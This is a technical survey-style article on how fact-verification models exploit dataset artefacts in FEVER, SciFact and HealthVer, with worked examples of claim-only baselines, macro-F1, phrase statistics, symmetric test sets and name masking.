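# Robustness of fact-verification models to out-of-domain claims and dataset artefacts

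## What fact-verification models do and how they are scored

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text supports or refutes a claim. Newspapers and specialist organisations such as PolitiFact do it by hand, and a single claim can take a professional several hours or days, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos note in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. A fact-verification model, or verifier, automates the central step. It reads a claim and some evidence and labels the claim as supported, refuted, or not enough information (NEI). It learns from a large collection of claims that people have labelled. Such collections contain accidental regularities, and a verifier that learns them can score well on claims from the same collection but fail on claims from elsewhere.

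Thorne (2022), in *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, gives the example of a claim that Phillip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The evidence is a Wikipedia sentence that names Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the right label is refuted. Given the same sentence, the claim that Yates directed the film would be supported, and the claim that the film made a profit would be NEI because the sentence does not mention money.

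The label describes how the claim relates to the evidence, not whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because the systems often don't assess the evidence. If the Wikipedia sentence named the wrong director, a perfect verifier would repeat the mistake.

### Finding evidence, then judging the claim

A full system has two stages. The retrieval stage searches a large body of text for documents relevant to the claim and selects the relevant sentences from them. The verifier then uses those sentences to label the claim. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) names the search as a key difference between fact verification and textual entailment, the older task of deciding whether one given sentence follows from another.

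The example about *Bullitt* comes from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims about Wikipedia introduced by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis (2020), in *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification*, call it the most popular and best-studied dataset for the task. Thorne and colleagues also built a simple two-stage system that fetched the five Wikipedia pages with the most similar wording to each claim, kept the five most similar sentences and passed them to a verifier. The system gave the right label for 50.9% of test claims. The figure fell to 31.9% when a verdict of supported or refuted counted only if the system had also found correct evidence. This stricter measure is now called the FEVER score.

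Most of the loss came from retrieval. Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of the system's failures by hand and found that retrieval had returned no correct evidence in 58% of them. The verifier had suitable evidence but misjudged it in only 14%.

Researchers who want to study the verifier alone therefore skip retrieval and supply gold evidence, the sentences that human annotators marked as deciding the claim. Robustness results obtained this way don't cover retrieval, and gold evidence also makes the verifier's task easier. Thorne trained a verifier on top of RoBERTa, a widely used pre-trained language model, and it labelled 88.5% of FEVER's development claims correctly with gold evidence. The same model reached 65.6% with retrieved sentences. Training it on retrieved sentences raised that to 77.2%.

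### How annotators made FEVER

Nobody collected FEVER's claims from newspapers or social media. Annotators wrote them to order. Each annotator received a sentence drawn at random from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page, along with short definitions of the terms it linked to, and wrote simple factual claims from it. The annotator then altered each claim in up to six ways. For the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines of Thorne and colleagues give these models:

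| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. |
| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. |

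According to Thorne's breakdown, altered versions make up roughly four in five of the claims. A second annotator, who saw the claim but not the sentence it was based on, searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim. The labels are fairly sound. When the researchers rechecked 227 examples, they judged 91.2% correct in both label and evidence, and found the wrong label on only four.

A claim's wording can give away its label even when the label is correct. Annotators could write a true claim by following the phrasing of the Wikipedia sentence, but a false one required them to invent something, and the guidelines allowed about a minute for each. People in that position tend to reuse the same devices. During trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim except by adding "not", so the team changed the interface to highlight every alteration that contained the word. But the example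 negation in the table simply uses "never" instead. If "never" appears mainly in claims that the second annotator correctly labels as refuted, a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of that label and ignore the evidence.

Thorne attributes the danger to annotators' unconscious habits, and it did occur in FEVER. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model given only FEVER's claims, without the evidence, reached 61.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. Researchers tried to prevent this in later datasets. For SciFact, a set of scientific claims, they trained annotators specifically in writing negations. *FEVEROUS* (2021), which adds tables to the evidence, describes steps to limit the patterns these habits produce.

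The evidence can also reveal the label. An NEI claim in FEVER has no evidence attached because the annotator found none, so anyone training a verifier on gold evidence has to supply some text for these claims. One option is a random Wikipedia sentence, but it is usually unrelated to the claim, and a model need only notice the mismatch. In Thorne's experiments, a verifier recognised 99% of NEI claims with random sentences, against 79% when the sentences came from pages retrieved for the claim. With random sentences, the RoBERTa verifier scored 94.9% in the gold-evidence test, well above the 88.5% quoted earlier. On retrieved evidence, however, it scored 61.5%, below the 65.6% of the model that had scored 88.5%, so the easier gold-evidence test had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

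### Artefacts and shifts

Both cases are dataset artefacts, which are patterns that arise from how people made a dataset and that let a model predict the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. A dataset can contain artefacts even if all its labels are correct.

An ordinary test set will not expose an artefact. Researchers usually train and test a model on separate parts of the same dataset, which is called in-domain testing. FEVER uses each Wikipedia page for claims in only one part, so a verifier can't succeed by memorising facts about pages from its training data. It can still succeed by learning how FEVER's annotators write, because the same team wrote the claims in both parts under the same guidelines.

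An out-of-domain test uses data that differ from the training data in topic, time, source or construction. The topic changes when, for example, a verifier trained on claims about films and footballers is tested on claims about vaccines. A change of time means that the facts may have changed. FEVER uses a copy of Wikipedia from June 2017, so the correct label for a claim about who holds an office may be different after an election. A change of source means that the claims or the evidence come from another kind of text, such as news reports, scientific abstracts or forum posts.

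Construction refers to how a dataset's claims originated. Annotators may have written them for the dataset, as in FEVER, or researchers may have collected claims that people had already made in earnest. Thorne's taxonomy of datasets separates construction from subject area, and two scientific datasets show why. SciFact's annotators wrote claims from the abstracts of research papers, while Climate-FEVER collected existing claims about climate change through a search engine. Both contain scientific content that is unfamiliar to a verifier trained on FEVER, but only Climate-FEVER also differs from FEVER in using existing claims. If the verifier scores lower on Climate-FEVER than on SciFact, construction may be one cause, but the two datasets also differ in other ways.

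Datasets may also define the labels differently. FEVER's guidelines tell annotators to label the claim that Shakira is Canadian as NEI when the evidence is "Shakira is a Colombian singer", because a person can hold two citizenships. Another team could reasonably label the claim as refuted. A verifier that had learned FEVER's convention perfectly would then lose points on that team's data, even though its reasoning was no worse.

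### Accuracy, macro-F1 and the majority-class rate

Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right label. It is simple but easy to misread, because it depends on how common each label is. If a test set has 730 supported claims, 170 refuted and 100 NEI, a model that answers "supported" every time without reading anything will be 73% accurate.

| Label | Claims with this label | Times the model gives it | Precision | Recall | F1 |
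|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 730 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Refuted | 170 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NEI | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always giving the most common label yields 73% accuracy on this test set. A verifier with 75% accuracy has barely improved on this majority-class rate.

Macro-F1 reveals the failure. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct (by convention zero if the model never uses it), and recall is the share of claims with that label that the model labels correctly. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Here macro-F1 is (0.84 + 0 + 0)/3, or 0.28.

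In the Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, systems had to decide whether a news article agreed with a headline, disagreed with it, only discussed it or was unrelated. Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues (2018), in *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task*, found that 72.8% of the pairs were unrelated, and that always answering "unrelated" gave a macro-F1 of 0.21. Systems that were good at recognising unrelated pairs could still do badly on other labels. The third-placed system, presented in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge* (2017), labelled 88.5% of the test pairs correctly but identified only 46 of the 697 articles that disagreed with their headline. The organisers ranked entries by their own weighted score. When Hanselowski and colleagues ranked the top three by macro-F1 instead, the second-placed system came first and the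 winner came third.

FEVER's development and test sets contain equal numbers of each of the three labels, so the majority-class rate is 33%. The rate is 50% in experiments that leave out NEI, and these are common enough that it is worth checking which labels were used before comparing two accuracies.

Macro-F1 still varies with the mix of labels, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. The always-supported model scores 0.28 on the set above and would score 0.17 on a balanced one, although it is useless on both. Average recall, which Opitz recommends considering where all labels should count equally, is 0.33 in either case. A fall in macro-F1 from one dataset to another may therefore partly reflect a different label mix, so each score should be reported alongside that of a trivial model on the same data. A second formula, also called macro-F1, averages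 precision and recall over the labels before combining them. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently.

### Ignoring artefacts and working on other data

A "robust" verifier can mean one that doesn't rely on artefacts of its training dataset, or one that works on a different dataset. The literature often conflates the two, as the example of a symmetric test set shows.

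In a symmetric test set, every claim and every piece of evidence appears equally often with each label, so neither predicts the label on its own. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced such a set for FEVER, on which a model that sees only the claim can do no better than random guessing. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses this set for what it calls out-of-distribution evaluation. The term is defensible because the link between wording and label differs from the one in training. But the set extends FEVER's own evaluation pairs, as *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes, and it still has the same kind of subject matter and short sentences as FEVER.

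Success on such a test is good evidence that a verifier no longer relies on the claim's wording, but not that it will work well on medical abstracts. A model can unlearn the link between "never" and the refuted label and still fail to match "myocardial infarction" with "heart attack". Thorne cites experiments in which models trained on FEVER transferred poorly to scientific claims.

A good score on a new dataset also doesn't prove that a verifier reads the evidence. If the annotators of both datasets often used "never" to write false claims, a verifier that had learned to link the word with falsehood could do well on both. Using collected claims doesn't prevent this, because politicians and fact-checkers also have habits of wording. On two datasets of real political and fact-checked claims, Thorne's models did better with the claim alone than with the claim and its accompanying text. Crediting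 a verifier with reading the evidence therefore requires comparing its score with that of a claim-only model on the same new data.

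## Checking a dataset for artefacts and building tests without them

The simplest way to look for an artefact is to give a model only the claim or only the evidence. A verifier is supposed to compare the two, so a model that sees only one should do little better than guess. If it does much better, the dataset contains cues that predict the label without that comparison. Counting phrases can then show which words are responsible, and comparing the evidence under each label can reveal cues other than wording. These checks can't remove the artefacts they find, so researchers need new examples, in which neither the claim nor the evidence alone gives away the label, to test whether a verifier really compares them.

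### Hiding the evidence

A claim-only model is an ordinary verifier that researchers train and test without the evidence. Comparing its score with the majority-class rate shows how much the claims alone help predict the labels, and comparing it with the full verifier's score shows how much the evidence adds.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* gives both scores for RoBERTa on FEVER and two collections of real claims, MultiFC (from fact-checking websites) and Liar-Plus (political statements).

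| Dataset | Accuracy, claim only (%) | Accuracy, claim and second text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.50 | 88.93 |
| FEVER without NEI | 79.09 | 92.24 |
| MultiFC | 46.02 | 44.83 |
| Liar-Plus | 28.74 | 20.48 |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.59 | 70.48 |

On FEVER, RoBERTa scores 28 points above the majority-class rate of 33% when given only the claim, and adding the evidence raises its score by another 27. Without the NEI class, guessing yields 50%, the claim adds 29 points, and the evidence adds only 13 more. A verifier could therefore get much of its score on an ordinary FEVER test from the claim alone. It may still use the evidence for claims whose wording would have been enough, but FEVER's own test set can't show whether it does.

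On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, the second text lowers accuracy. The researchers say this is because the text isn't evidence that decides the claim, so a good score on either dataset doesn't show that a model can verify claims. They also give 33% as the expected score if claims carried no information about their labels, but that figure holds only for three equally common labels. In the true-or-false version of Liar-Plus, always giving the more common answer scores at least 50%, so the 72.59% should be compared with that baseline.

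### Hiding the claim

The same test works the other way round. In *Automatic Fake News Detection*, Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021) reasoned that a model which weighs a claim against evidence should do better with both than with either alone. They took 13,581 claims rated by PolitiFact and 5,069 rated by Snopes, another fact-checking site. For evidence, they searched Google for each claim and kept the text snippets from the top ten results, leaving out the site the claim came from. They then trained three models: a random forest (many decision trees that vote) on word counts; an LSTM (an older type of neural network that reads text in sequence); and BERT, the pre-trained language model on which RoBERTa is based.

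| Model | Test claims | Macro-F1, claim only | Macro-F1, evidence only | Macro-F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snopes | 0.231 | 0.280 | 0.271 |
| Random forest | PolitiFact | 0.255 | 0.299 | 0.304 |
| LSTM | Snopes | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| LSTM | PolitiFact | 0.237 | 0.295 | 0.294 |
| BERT | Snopes | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.313 |
| BERT | PolitiFact | 0.282 | 0.359 | 0.292 |

The best PolitiFact score came from a BERT model given only the evidence, without the claim. Adding the claim lowered its score by 0.067. In the other five rows, the scores for evidence alone and for evidence with the claim differ by less than 0.01, and the researchers give no error margins, so those rows show only that the claim added next to nothing. On Snopes, where 64.3% of the claims are false, none of the models was as accurate as one that always predicts "false".

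Hansen and colleagues conclude that the snippets carry a signal even without the claim, because the search engine returns different material for true and false claims. They don't identify the signal, but one likely source is pages that debunk a false claim, since the researchers removed only the site where each claim originated. A model that relied on this signal alone would depend on Google's behaviour, and it couldn't tell "the earth is round" from "the earth is flat" if both searches returned the same snippets. A follow-up with the same main title, *Automatic Fake News Detection* (2022), adds that a search for a ridiculous claim can return evidence that looks reasonable to anyone who hasn't seen the claim.

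Hansen and colleagues also removed the snippets one by one. The random forest and the LSTM that used both inputs lost performance quickly, while the BERT model barely changed. It had mostly relied on the claim, even though another BERT model used the same evidence to reach 0.359.

### Finding the phrases responsible

Neither test identifies the words that give a label away. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* finds them with local mutual information (LMI), which measures how strongly and how often a phrase *w* goes with a label *l*:

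LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log( *p*(*l*|*w*) / *p*(*l*) )

To calculate it for two-word phrases, one counts every pair of neighbouring words in the claims. *p*(*l*) is the share of all these pairs that occur in claims with the label *l*, and *p*(*l*|*w*) is the same share for the phrase *w* alone. If the phrase is unrelated to the label, the two are equal, so their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The logarithm is positive if the phrase occurs with the label more often than pairs do overall, and negative if it does so less often. *p*(*w*, *l*) is the share of all pairs that are this phrase in a claim with this label, and multiplying by it gives common phrases more weight.

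The counts below are invented for a dataset with 1,000,000 word pairs. Of these, 200,000 occur in refuted claims, so *p*(*l*) for the refuted label is 0.2. The logarithm is natural, but another base would rescale every value without changing the ranking.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Of these, in refuted claims | Share refuted | Log of ratio | LMI, in millionths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,000 | 800 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1,109 |
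| vehemently denies | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 8 |
| in the | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| at least | 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | −1.39 | −69 |

Ranking phrases by the share of their examples that are refuted would put "vehemently denies" first, although a phrase that occurs five times in a large dataset can hardly affect a model's score. Local mutual information (LMI) ranks "did not" far higher because the phrase is strongly associated with refutation and appears in 800 refuted examples.

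In FEVER's real training data, "did not" also came first for the refuted label. These are some of the ten highest-ranked phrases:

| Phrase | LMI, in millionths | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1,478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
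| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

Refuted claims make up only 20% of FEVER's training claims, so even "to be", at 0.50, is well above the expected rate. They make up 33% of the development claims, which probably explains part of the rise in the last column. FEVER's team had tried to discourage negating claims by simply inserting "not", and several of these phrases negate a claim in other ways.

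The list for supported claims includes "at least" and "least one". These fit the instruction to make a claim more general, because a vaguer version of a true claim is usually still true. The list for NEI is less informative and includes "Wyatt Earp", "Will Ferrell" and "Tim Rice", none of whom appears in the development claims. A high LMI can reflect either an annotator's habit or which people were in the sample, so it's worth repeating the count on separate data before treating a phrase as a cue. For the strongest 50 to 100 phrases under the supported and refuted labels, the shares in the training and development data had correlations between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers estimate that give-away phrases could affect 34.3% of refuted development claims, 32.8% of supported ones and 16.2% of NEI ones.

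Finding a cue in a dataset does not prove that a particular verifier relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this reliance automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing a short piece of code to detect each one. The procedure keeps patterns that are associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but for which the associated label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often on these examples, a language model edits out the pattern while preserving the meaning, and a fall in the classifier's confidence in the label counts as evidence of reliance.

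Ravuru and Srivastava ran this procedure on MNLI, a large dataset for textual entailment, where the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. BERT relied on nine of the ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six, and RoBERTa wasn't affected by the contradiction cues that misled BERT. Two verifiers trained on the same flawed dataset may therefore need different corrections. The procedure depends on a second language model to check whether an edit preserved the meaning, and Ravuru and Srivastava didn't apply it to fact verification.

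### Cues that are not words

Phrase counts can't detect cues that aren't phrases, such as structural ones. Two medical datasets show how a structural cue can arise and how large its effect can be.

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a dataset of 1,409 claims. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in which one scientific article cites another. They didn't see the cited article's abstract, which later served as evidence, so they couldn't copy its phrasing. Citing sentences normally agree with their source, so an expert created refuted claims by negating some of the originals, taking care to avoid obvious words such as "not". Other annotators then compared each claim with the cited abstract and marked the sentences that supported or refuted it. They labelled 37% of cases NEI because the abstract did neither.

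The care taken over negation seems to have worked. On SciFact's development set, a RoBERTa model that saw only the claim reached 44.5%, compared with 75.7% when evidence was included. The most common label accounts for 41% of the claims. A model that saw only the abstract reached 53.3%. Wadden and colleagues describe this as poor, but it is 12 points above the majority-class rate and suggests that the evidence contained more clues to the label than the claims did.

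Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues introduced HealthVer in *Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims* (2021). They entered 80 common questions about COVID-19 into Bing and extracted 1,855 claims from the results. They then took 738 passages of evidence from scientific abstracts and labelled 14,330 pairs of claim and passage. They deliberately included passages for NEI claims too, and instructed annotators to prefer ones that were relevant but inconclusive, pointing out that SciFact, like FEVER, supplies no evidence for NEI claims, so researchers have to add it themselves.

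*Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) shows what happens when the evidence for NEI claims is left blank. Kumar trained four models: BioLinkBERT, which is designed for biomedical text, and the small language models Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. Each was trained on 1,008 SciFact examples and, in a separate run, on 1,008 HealthVer examples. The SciFact evidence consisted of the sentences that annotators had marked. NEI claims have no marked sentences, so the evidence was blank in all 243 NEI training examples. The other 765 all had evidence, averaging about 219 characters. The test examples followed the same pattern, so a model could recognise every NEI claim by checking whether the evidence was blank.

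All four models trained on SciFact did recognise every one. The next table gives their macro-F1 in percent, with the F1 for NEI in brackets.

| Model | Tested on SciFact, trained on SciFact | Tested on SciFact, trained on HealthVer | Tested on HealthVer, trained on HealthVer | Tested on HealthVer, trained on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 (100.0) | 53.3 (67.1) | 62.4 (76.6) | 31.5 (0.3) |
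| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 (100.0) | 59.2 (63.1) | 65.1 (71.3) | 36.0 (8.0) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 (100.0) | 37.9 (46.7) | 53.6 (64.5) | 43.2 (27.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 (100.0) | 69.3 (74.3) | 65.2 (62.7) | 44.4 (20.1) |

On HealthVer, where every claim comes with text, the SciFact-trained models almost lost the ability to recognise NEI. BioLinkBERT identified one of the 727 NEI examples and labelled 647 of the others supported and 79 refuted.

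The blank fields also affect the paper's main comparison. Kumar reports that Mistral-7B beat GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model with no training on SciFact, by 88.4% to 85.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Mistral-7B leads only when the NEI label is included. Averaged over the supported and refuted labels alone, GPT-4o scores 87.3% and Mistral-7B 82.6%. Kumar also argues that training taught Mistral-7B to use the evidence, because it answered NEI to the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol" while GPT-4o answered "refuted" from its own knowledge. But the evidence for that claim was blank, so a model that had learned only to detect blank fields would also have answered NEI.

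The cue also comes from Kumar's preparation of the data and isn't inherent in SciFact. Kumar cites Wadden and colleagues for the practice of using marked sentences as input. But for NEI claims, Wadden and colleagues trained and tested their labelling model on the sentences of the cited abstract closest in wording to the claim. Sarrouti and colleagues had already described the missing evidence in 2021. Kumar's contribution is to measure how much a model gains from it.

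### Does the collapse rule out domain shift?

Kumar also argues from the transfer results that the blank fields caused the collapse. If differences in subject and style between the datasets were to blame, Kumar reasons, models should do badly in both directions, but the collapse is "strictly one-directional". The amount of data can't explain it either, since both training sets are the same size.

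The premise is doubtful because a change of domain needn't be equally hard in both directions. SciFact's claims each state one finding, while many HealthVer claims combine several, and transfer from complex claims to simple ones may be easier than the reverse. Sarrouti and colleagues suggest this as a partial explanation for their results. They trained a BERT model on HealthVer that scored 61.0% macro-F1 on FEVER, while one trained on FEVER scored 36.3% on HealthVer. FEVER's training set was almost 14 times as large, so HealthVer's advantage didn't come from more data, although FEVER's missing NEI evidence may again have contributed.

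Kumar's figures don't show a one-way collapse either. Qwen2.5-3B scored higher when trained on SciFact and tested on HealthVer (43.2%) than in the opposite direction (37.9%). The other three models scored higher when trained on HealthVer and tested on SciFact, but HealthVer is the harder test, and even models trained on it reach only 54% to 65%. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and measures how much a model loses by training on the other dataset. Mistral-7B loses 21 points on HealthVer and 19 on SciFact, Phi-3-mini 29 and 27, and BioLinkBERT 31 and 34. These three models show hardly any asymmetry, while Qwen2.5-3B loses far more on SciFact (49 points) than on HealthVer (10).

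The SciFact losses partly reflect the perfect NEI scores of models trained on SciFact. Without NEI, the average F1 for supported and refuted claims shows that BioLinkBERT scores 35 points lower on SciFact when trained on HealthVer instead of SciFact, but only 8 points lower on HealthVer when trained on SciFact instead of HealthVer. For Mistral-7B, the losses are 16 and 10 points. HealthVer-trained models therefore have considerable trouble with SciFact, especially its refuted claims, and blank evidence can't be the reason because those claims all have evidence.

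The blank fields also affect models trained on HealthVer and tested on SciFact, because all 112 NEI claims in the SciFact test have no evidence. An instruction-following model choosing between supported, refuted and not enough information will tend towards the last when it receives no information, which may explain Mistral-7B's 74.3% on these claims. Kumar instead treats the score as a sign of "genuine epistemic reasoning" that carries over to SciFact. Kumar's scoring also counts uninterpretable answers as NEI, which could raise the figure for the three language models, though not for BioLinkBERT. The SciFact NEI claims show how a model responds to an empty field, whereas HealthVer tests whether it can recognise that a relevant passage is inconclusive.

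The results do support a narrower conclusion. SciFact-trained models lost almost all their ability to recognise NEI when the blank fields disappeared, probably because they had learned to look for those fields. It is unknown how much of the overall fall comes from this. To find out, one could fill SciFact's NEI examples with sentences from the cited abstracts, as Wadden and colleagues did, and train the same models again. If they still failed on HealthVer, domain shift would be the likelier cause. *VerifAI* (2026) reports something close to this test. Its DeBERTa model, another relative of BERT, was trained on a version of SciFact that pairs claims with abstracts. It scored 0.44 F1 on HealthVer, the same as Kumar's Mistral-7B. If the NEI pairs contained the text of the abstracts, blank evidence can't explain that low score.

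Dataset builders can catch this kind of cue by tabulating simple properties of the evidence for each label, such as its length, its source and the number of words it shares with the claim. A claim-only model would not have revealed the blank evidence fields, because it takes only the claim as input.

### From one pair to four

Removing known cues leaves the unknown ones in place. The symmetric test set of *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* takes another approach, which is to keep the cues but make them useless. It turns each FEVER pair into four:

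1. Take a claim and its evidence from FEVER, with the label supported or refuted.
2. Write a new claim and new evidence that have the same label as the original pair but describe a contrary fact. The new evidence must have the opposite relation to the original claim, and the original evidence must have the opposite relation to the new claim.
3. Combine each claim with the other's evidence, which gives two more pairs with the opposite label.

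One of the originals, with its evidence slightly reworded, is a refuted claim about the basketball player Magic Johnson:

| Claim | Evidence | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Refuted | FEVER |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Refuted | New |
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | He played for the Giants and no other team. | Supported | Combined |
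| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | He was the Lakers' point guard for 13 seasons. | Supported | Combined |

The claim with "did not" appears twice, once as refuted and once as supported. A claim-only model receives the same input both times and has to give the same answer, so it is right once and wrong once. This holds for every claim in the set, so the model's accuracy is exactly 50% whatever it has learned. The same is true of an evidence-only model. Every phrase in a claim also occurs equally often with each label, so *p*(*l*|*w*) equals *p*(*l*) and the phrase's LMI is zero.

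The researchers made the full set of 956 pairs from 99 supported and 140 refuted FEVER pairs. They left out the "not enough info" (NEI) class because such examples are easy to generate. Two people independently labelled 285 pairs and agreed with the intended label in 94% of cases, so the new sentences are mostly sound.

The next table compares accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims with accuracy on the newly generated pairs. NSMN was the leading system in the FEVER competition, and ESIM is an older neural model for comparing two sentences.

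| Model | FEVER development claims (%) | Generated pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

The researchers attribute these falls of 23 to 28 points to cues in the training data. They left the original pairs out of the scores because they had picked only originals that NSMN labelled correctly. Without the originals, the labels no longer balance exactly for every claim, so 50% is only a rough estimate of a claim-only model's score.

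Later results on an enlarged version of the set are higher. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that, after ordinary FEVER training, BERT scored 74.8% and RoBERTa 78.3% on symmetric data, compared with 86.9% and 88.1% on FEVER itself with all three labels. This version pairs each claim with both supporting and refuting evidence, so it presumably includes original pairs, which would explain part of the difference from the earlier 58.3%. A claim-only model can't exceed 50% on a complete symmetric set, so both models must have used the evidence for many of the claims, although the artefacts still distorted their judgement.

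Symmetry rules out only cues that lie wholly in the claim or wholly in the evidence. In another example from the set, one claim calls the actor Tim Roth English and the other calls him American, and the two pieces of evidence differ in the same way. A model can label all four pairs correctly by checking whether the same nationality appears in both texts. That check works for short sentences but would fail on a passage that mentions several people. The set also contains only Wikipedia text and imitations of it, so it tests for one known weakness and not for performance on other sources. The paper that introduced the set proposes reweighting the training examples to correct that weakness.

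### Artefact or plausibility

A claim-only model could succeed without relying on artefacts. People can reject many false claims from general knowledge, without looking anything up. A model pre-trained on Wikipedia may be doing the same, in which case its 61.5% on FEVER would reflect knowledge rather than annotators' habits.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* tested this with two versions of InferSent, a sentence model that represents each word as a list of numbers. One version used numbers from GloVe, which derives them from how words are used in a large body of text. The other used random numbers, so it started with no information about what words meant. The claim-only score was 57.3% with GloVe and 54.1% with random numbers, so most of the 24-point advantage over guessing remained without pre-trained knowledge. A model with random numbers can still learn facts from FEVER's 145,000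 training claims, but FEVER divides Wikipedia pages between training and test data, which limits how much those facts would help. Together with the phrase counts, this result makes annotators' habits the better explanation for most of FEVER's claim-only score. BERT's further gain, to 61.7%, could come from knowledge or from better detection of the same habits.

The objection is stronger for claims that weren't written for a dataset. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* attributes the predictability of the labels in MultiFC and Liar-Plus to political viewpoints. HealthVer may contain a different kind of real information. Its claim-only model reached 50.0% accuracy, 10 points above the majority-class rate, compared with 80.7% with evidence. Sarrouti and colleagues kept test claims out of the training set, but they didn't divide the 80 questions between the training and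 test sets. A model could therefore learn from the training claims what the research generally found about a subject such as vitamin D, and apply it to a test claim on the same subject.

Such knowledge would be useful for judging whether a claim is worth checking, but in verification it causes the same problem as an artefact, because the label is supposed to depend on the evidence supplied. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* gives the example of the claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was correct until she won in July 2019. A verifier that relied on what it had learned about Halep before then would still label the claim supported, even when given an updated Wikipedia page. One that relied on the phrase "failed to" would have labelled it refuted all along, which was wrong until she won.

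## Masking names and other words with category tags

Masking, also called delexicalisation, replaces selected words with tags for their category, so that a verifier can't use what it has learned about a particular name, such as Simona Halep. "Halep" becomes "person" and "July 2019" becomes "date", both in the training data and in every claim and piece of evidence the verifier later has to label. Masking doesn't change the model's design, so it works with any verifier. However, a tag can hide information needed to label a claim correctly.

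Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, give the phrase "American Author" as an example of a cue worth hiding. They found it in 34 statements, 31 of which (91%) had the same label. So few statements can hardly matter in a dataset the size of FEVER, so the case for masking depends on whether there are many such phrases and whether models rely on them.

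They looked for that weight in decomposable attention, a 2016 model that matches the words of the claim with those of the evidence. Each word's attention weight sets how much it contributes to the comparison. They trained one copy on FEVER and another on data from the Fake News Challenge (FNC), then ran both on FEVER claims. For the claims that only the FEVER copy labelled correctly, they picked out the evidence words that ranked in the FNC copy's top three by weight but not in the FEVER copy's. Most were nouns, and 43% of the noun phrases were named entities, such as names and dates.

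This is weak evidence that names caused the mistakes, because nouns are common in any encyclopedia and the researchers don't say what share of all the evidence words were nouns. Masking the names and measuring the effect is a better test.

### Four ways to hide a name

Suntwal and colleagues found the names with CoreNLP, a language-processing toolkit from Stanford, and compared four ways of treating them. Their example is a claim about the Airbus A380. The table leaves out the date of the aircraft's first flight, which the evidence sentence also gives.

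| Treatment | Claim | Evidence, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| None | With Singapore Airlines, the Airbus A380 entered commercial service. | The A380 entered commercial service on 25 October 2007 with Singapore Airlines. |
| Deletion | With, the entered commercial service. | The A380 entered commercial service on with. |
| Plain tags | With organization, the miscellaneous entered commercial service. | The A380 entered commercial service on date with organization. |
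| Overlap-aware tags | With organization-c1, the misc-c1 entered commercial service. | The A380 entered commercial service on date-e2 with organization-c1. |
| Overlap-aware and supersense tags | With organization-c1, the artifact-c1 motion-c1 commercial act-c1. | The A380 motion-c1 commercial act-c1 on date-e4 with organization-c1. |

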